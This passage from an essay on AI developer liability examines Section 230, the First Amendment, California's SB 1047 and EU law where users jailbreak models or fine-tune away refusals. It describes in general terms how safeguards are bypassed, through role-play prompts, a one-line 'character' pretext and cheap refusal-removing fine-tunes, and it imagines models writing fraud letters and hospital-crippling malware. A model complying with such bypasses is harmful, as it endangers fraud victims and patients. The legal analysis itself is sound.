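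Suppose the fraudster claims to be a novelist and asks for a letter that would persuade a lonely pensioner to move her savings. The model writes one with a made-up frozen account, bank official and deadline. The defence would probably fail because the model supplied nearly everything that makes the letter fraudulent.

The length of a prompt is a poor guide to whether the user or the model produced the harmful content. A saboteur might write 2,000 words of role-play to get past a model's refusals without including any malware. If the model then writes the code that shuts down a hospital's computers, the harmful content came from the model.

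A pending suit against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, falls in between. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that three Tennessee teenagers allege Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. If so, a user supplied the photographs, but Grok added the sexual content that made them unlawful, which would count against xAI under the *Roommates.com* test.

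### How design changes the outcome

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that AI should not have blanket immunity and that whether Section 230 applies depends on technical details. A system that copies a passage from a web page resembles a search engine and has a fairly good claim to protection, but the claim is weaker if the system writes a new passage or adds a false statement to a summary. A single chatbot may do all of these in one conversation, so a court might have to examine how it produced the answer in dispute.

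A developer without immunity may still win on causation. Henderson and colleagues suggest that elaborate prompting or fine-tuning by the user may break the causal chain between developer and harm. On that reasoning, stronger safeguards would bring stronger legal protection, because a user would have to work harder to defeat them. OpenAI would struggle to make this argument about Adam Raine, whose workaround was a one-line claim that he was building a character.

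The argument is less certain for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes more deliberate effort than typing a prompt, which helps the developer. But it is also a well-known way to remove refusals, so a court that focused on foreseeability might give the extra effort little weight.

Henderson and colleagues also worry that current law might reward developers for taking a hands-off approach to safety. A developer that trains its model to prefer some answers over others helps shape the output, so it looks more like a co-author under Section 230. If it also tests the model for dangerous answers, a plaintiff can later accuse it of ignoring the risks it found. A developer that did neither could claim to supply a neutral tool.

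Negligence law counters the incentive to stay hands-off, because skipping standard precautions is evidence of carelessness. Section 230 also separately protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material, though it is unclear how far that covers training a model to refuse. The incentive to stay hands-off would be strongest if courts granted developers immunity for being neutral, because that would end a negligence claim before anyone examined their precautions.

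### The First Amendment

Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output as speech. The amendment limits private lawsuits as well as legislation, so this defence could defeat a tort claim even where Section 230 does not apply. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*, but the judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that a language model's output is speech. She did allow the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights.

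*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. FIRE points out that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades, and filed a brief supporting an early appeal. The settlement left open whether the First Amendment bars such claims against chatbot developers.

Even if model output is speech, some speech has no constitutional protection. Two cases show how a court might treat dangerous instructions. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its guide. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the appeal, that it intended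 to help criminals.

A developer that trained its model to refuse harmful requests can say that it intended to prevent harm, so on this point safeguards help the defence even when they fail. The defence is weaker if the victim complains about the developer's conduct, such as keeping an account open after repeated warnings of fraud. Malware is also harder to defend than a mushroom guide because it does its damage by running on a computer, without anyone having to read it.

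Rulings since *Garcia* have mostly postponed the constitutional question. In the Florida State University case, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff has asked the court to reject a First Amendment defence. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a Minnesota law against AI "nudification" tools while xAI challenges it. The decision, quoted by Gizmodo, rested on xAI's failure to show irreparable harm. The judge called the constitutional issues complex and said that a ruling on them would come soon.

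## How statutes divide responsibility after a modification

Under tort law, judges and juries divide responsibility after someone has been hurt, but a legislature can divide it in advance. In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have done so for the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill expressly addressed models that someone other than the developer had changed.

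### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100m. If fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10m, the fine-tuned version became a new covered model and the fine-tuner became its developer. A state agency could later change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

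The bill covered only "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500m of damage. The fraud victim and the hospital patient would therefore have had to rely on ordinary tort law, which the bill left in place.

Suppose a company spends $150m on computing to train an open-weight model. A hobbyist spends $2,000 on fine-tuning that removes the refusals, then posts the altered copy online. A saboteur uses that copy to attack power and water systems across California, causing $600m of damage but no casualties.

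The hobbyist spent far too little to count as a developer, so they had no duties under the bill. The company, however, needed a written safety protocol before training that explained how its tests would assess "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A company that tested only the version that refused dangerous requests would have struggled to show that it had complied.

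The company did not have to be able to shut down the hobbyist's copy, because the shutdown requirement covered only models under its control.

### The $10m puzzle

Some of the company's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10m. Read literally, this excludes the hobbyist's copy because its fine-tuning cost less than $10m.

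The literal reading gives odd results. If 10^26 operations cost $100m, then 3×10^25 cost $30m. Fine-tunes costing between $10m and $30m would be derivatives of the original model, and more expensive ones would be new covered models. Those costing less than $10m, which include nearly every attempt to remove refusals, would be neither.

This looks like a drafting mistake. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June had only the upper limit on operations, so every cheap fine-tune counted as a derivative. Later amendments added the $10m figure to protect small fine-tuners, but put it in the definition of a derivative as well as the definition of a new covered model.

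Supporters read the bill as though the problem did not exist. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, concludes that the original developer remains responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10m. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, did treat $10m as a minimum for fine-tuned derivatives, but it also mistook the upper limit on operations for a minimum.

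On either reading, the hobbyist has no duties and the company must test for modifications, because the definition of a post-training modification sets no minimum cost. The company also remains responsible for releasing the original model, which may have materially enabled the attack.

The literal reading would affect duties concerning derivatives, such as taking reasonable care to make a derivative's actions traceable. It would also let the company argue that the attack came from a model outside the statute. The state could reply that the hobbyist had only unlocked abilities the company had trained and published. It could add that the copy became a derivative once the saboteur connected it to hacking tools, because a copy "combined with other software" counted as a derivative regardless of cost.

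### Causation and penalties

The bill did not define "materially enable". Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, states that a developer would not be liable if the wrongdoer could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This resembles the marginal-risk reasoning that defendants use in tort cases.

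A separate exclusion covered harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer therefore could not use this exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model would have given the same answer.

Only the state's Attorney General could sue under the bill. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for later violations. The company in the example would face up to $15m for a first violation. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which might be far larger given the $600m loss. The bill voided any contract term shifting this liability to users, so the company could not have used a licence to pass it to the hobbyist.

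To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar developers. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

### The dispute over the bill

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a small addition to existing law. In a letter to two investment firms, Wiener (2024) pointed out that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer in tort. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, told CalMatters that the bill applied the same standards to makers of other products and to technology companies, and that these companies feared liability because they were not used to it (*Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024).

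In May, a coalition opposed to the bill objected to holding developers liable for uses "over which they have no control", in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association. Amendments in August replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with one of reasonable care, and restricted the bill to harms that the developer had caused or materially enabled. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

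The changes did not satisfy the business lobby. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared the bill to requiring an engine designer to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and holding the designer "automatically liable" if somebody did. The comparison does not fit the amended text, under which a developer that took reasonable care had not broken the rule.

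The Chamber's better example was a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the developer had not used. The developer may have left that data out deliberately, which is the most promising precaution available for open weights, and the fine-tuning would undo it. Under the bill, the developer's tests would still have had to address such modifications, but a court might well find that most of the danger came from the added data.

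The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng objected to regulating models at all. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (2024), Ng argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that manufacturers would stop making useful motors if they were liable for every bomb. He concluded that regulators should address particular applications instead. A second letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, added that a jury might decide years later that precautions taken in good faith had not been "reasonable".

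Anthropic (2024) had an answer to the motor analogy. In July, before the amendments, it agreed that a court should not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the maker cannot prevent the attack. But it argued that AI developers can in principle train a model not to help with destruction, so they should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This argument works best for closed models, because users can fine-tune the refusals out of open ones.

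Ng's alternative, application-level liability, also has a gap. It works when a business builds a product on someone else's model, as in the earlier example of a university's diagnostic tool. But no such business is involved in the saboteur's attack, so the victims would have nobody to sue who could pay.

The large developers took different positions:

- **Meta** opposed the bill before the amendments. Its June letter, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, objected that the required safety benchmarks did not exist and that the obligations on open-source providers were unrealistic. Meta also argued, according to CalMatters, that developers would release fewer open models if they feared being held responsible for every use.
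- **Google**, also before the amendments, warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.
- **OpenAI** opposed the amended bill. OpenAI (2024) wanted federal rules because the risks concerned national security, and its letter did not discuss liability for misuse or fine-tuning. Wiener replied, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that the company had not criticised a single provision.
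- **Anthropic** declined to support the original bill. It wanted the state to stop prescribing precautions and instead hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes. If a weak safety plan materially contributed to one, the developer should share liability even where a "downstream actor" had partly caused it. After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain.

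Anthropic had also asked for a fine-tuning threshold of $10m or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Someone fine-tuning a model that cost $1bn would have had to spend $100m before taking over as its developer. The legislature adopted only the $10m figure.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for ignoring whether systems were used in high-risk settings, which echoes Ng's point about applications. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, but did not mention liability for misuse or fine-tuning. California's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it as a bill based on disclosure rather than prescriptive technical requirements. The law does not specify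 who is liable when someone removes a model's safeguards.

### The European rules

The EU deals with regulatory duties and compensation in separate laws. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An early draft of SB 1047, quoted by Mowshowitz in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, used a similar ratio of 25%.

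If the company in the example used 1.5×10^26 operations, a modifier would become a provider at 5×10^25. The hobbyist's $2,000 would buy far less computing power than that. The company would keep its duties for the original model, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Open release does not exempt the largest models from that duty. Both systems therefore put the regulatory burden on the original developer when removing safeguards is cheap. Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because a small modification can greatly change what a model will do.

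Fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims, but victims can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so models released before then remain under the older rules. The injured patient could use the directive because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but it does not cover purely financial loss like the fraud victim's.

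Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. This creates a difficulty for careful developers, because a hobbyist's removal of a model's refusals may not count as substantial if the developer had already assessed that risk.

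The original developer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. A victim could reply, as with component parts in American law, that the model was already defective. Courts will have to decide how much protection the public is entitled to expect from downloadable weights.

If the original model was defective, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which resembles a jailbreak. That person's crime would not by itself relieve the developer of liability, but the victim must still prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

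The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption should protect a hobbyist who publishes a model, but it is less clear how far it protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, leaving those claims mostly to national law.

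### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects developers from some or all liability if they meet stated conditions. SB 1047 did not contain one and treated a good safety protocol only as evidence of reasonable care. Three other bills would have given developers more protection. California's SB 813 relied on private certification, the federal RISE Act addressed professionals' use of AI, and Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, applied to catastrophes.

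| | SB 813 (2025 draft) | RISE Act (2025) | SB 3444 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | The model holds a safety certificate | The developer publishes a model card and design specification, and explains the system's limits to professional users | The developer publishes its safety protocol and transparency reports |
| **Who certifies** | Private bodies approved by the state | Nobody; a court checks if someone sues | Nobody; a court checks if someone sues |
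| **Claims affected** | Personal injury and property damage | Errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client | Harm to at least 100 people through death or serious injury, or at least $1bn of property damage |
| **If a compliant safeguard fails** | The certificate helps the developer defend the claim | The developer is immune unless its conduct was at least reckless | The developer is immune unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly |

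The RISE Act would do little for a developer whose model a fraudster jailbroke, because the fraudster is not a professional serving a client. SB 3444 directly addresses misuse, but oddly, it would make suing harder for victims when the damage is greater. The $600m attack would fall below its threshold, so the victims could still sue for ordinary carelessness. If the same attack caused $1.2bn of property damage, they would have to prove recklessness or intent.

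If a statute makes a certificate a complete defence, the case ends once the developer produces it, even if the certifier missed an obvious weakness. If the certificate only creates a presumption of reasonable care, the victim can rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the developer learned of a new jailbreak after certification and did nothing.

Critics worry that developers will do no more than the safe harbor requires. Suppose a developer already qualifies for complete immunity, and an extra precaution costing $1m would prevent $5m of expected harm. Negligence law would give the developer a reason to take the precaution, but the safe harbor removes that reason. Private certifiers may make this worse if developers can choose the most lenient one. In a related concern, Anthropic warned in 2024 that disclosure rules alone would let companies publish very weak safety plans and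 face little more than public disapproval.

Supporters can reply that developers need to know in advance what the law expects, especially when juries may disagree about "reasonable" care. A legislature could partly answer the objection by requiring certifiers to update their standards and withdraw certificates when safeguards stop working. A presumption would also give developers more incentive to improve than full immunity would.

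### Public opinion

Polls on SB 1047 gave very different results depending on who wrote the question. In August 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a bill requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. 70% supported it and 13% opposed it. In its own poll, the California Chamber of Commerce described a new state regulator, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and companies leaving the state. 28% were in favour and 46% against. Neither question mentioned a user who had deliberately removed a model's safeguards.
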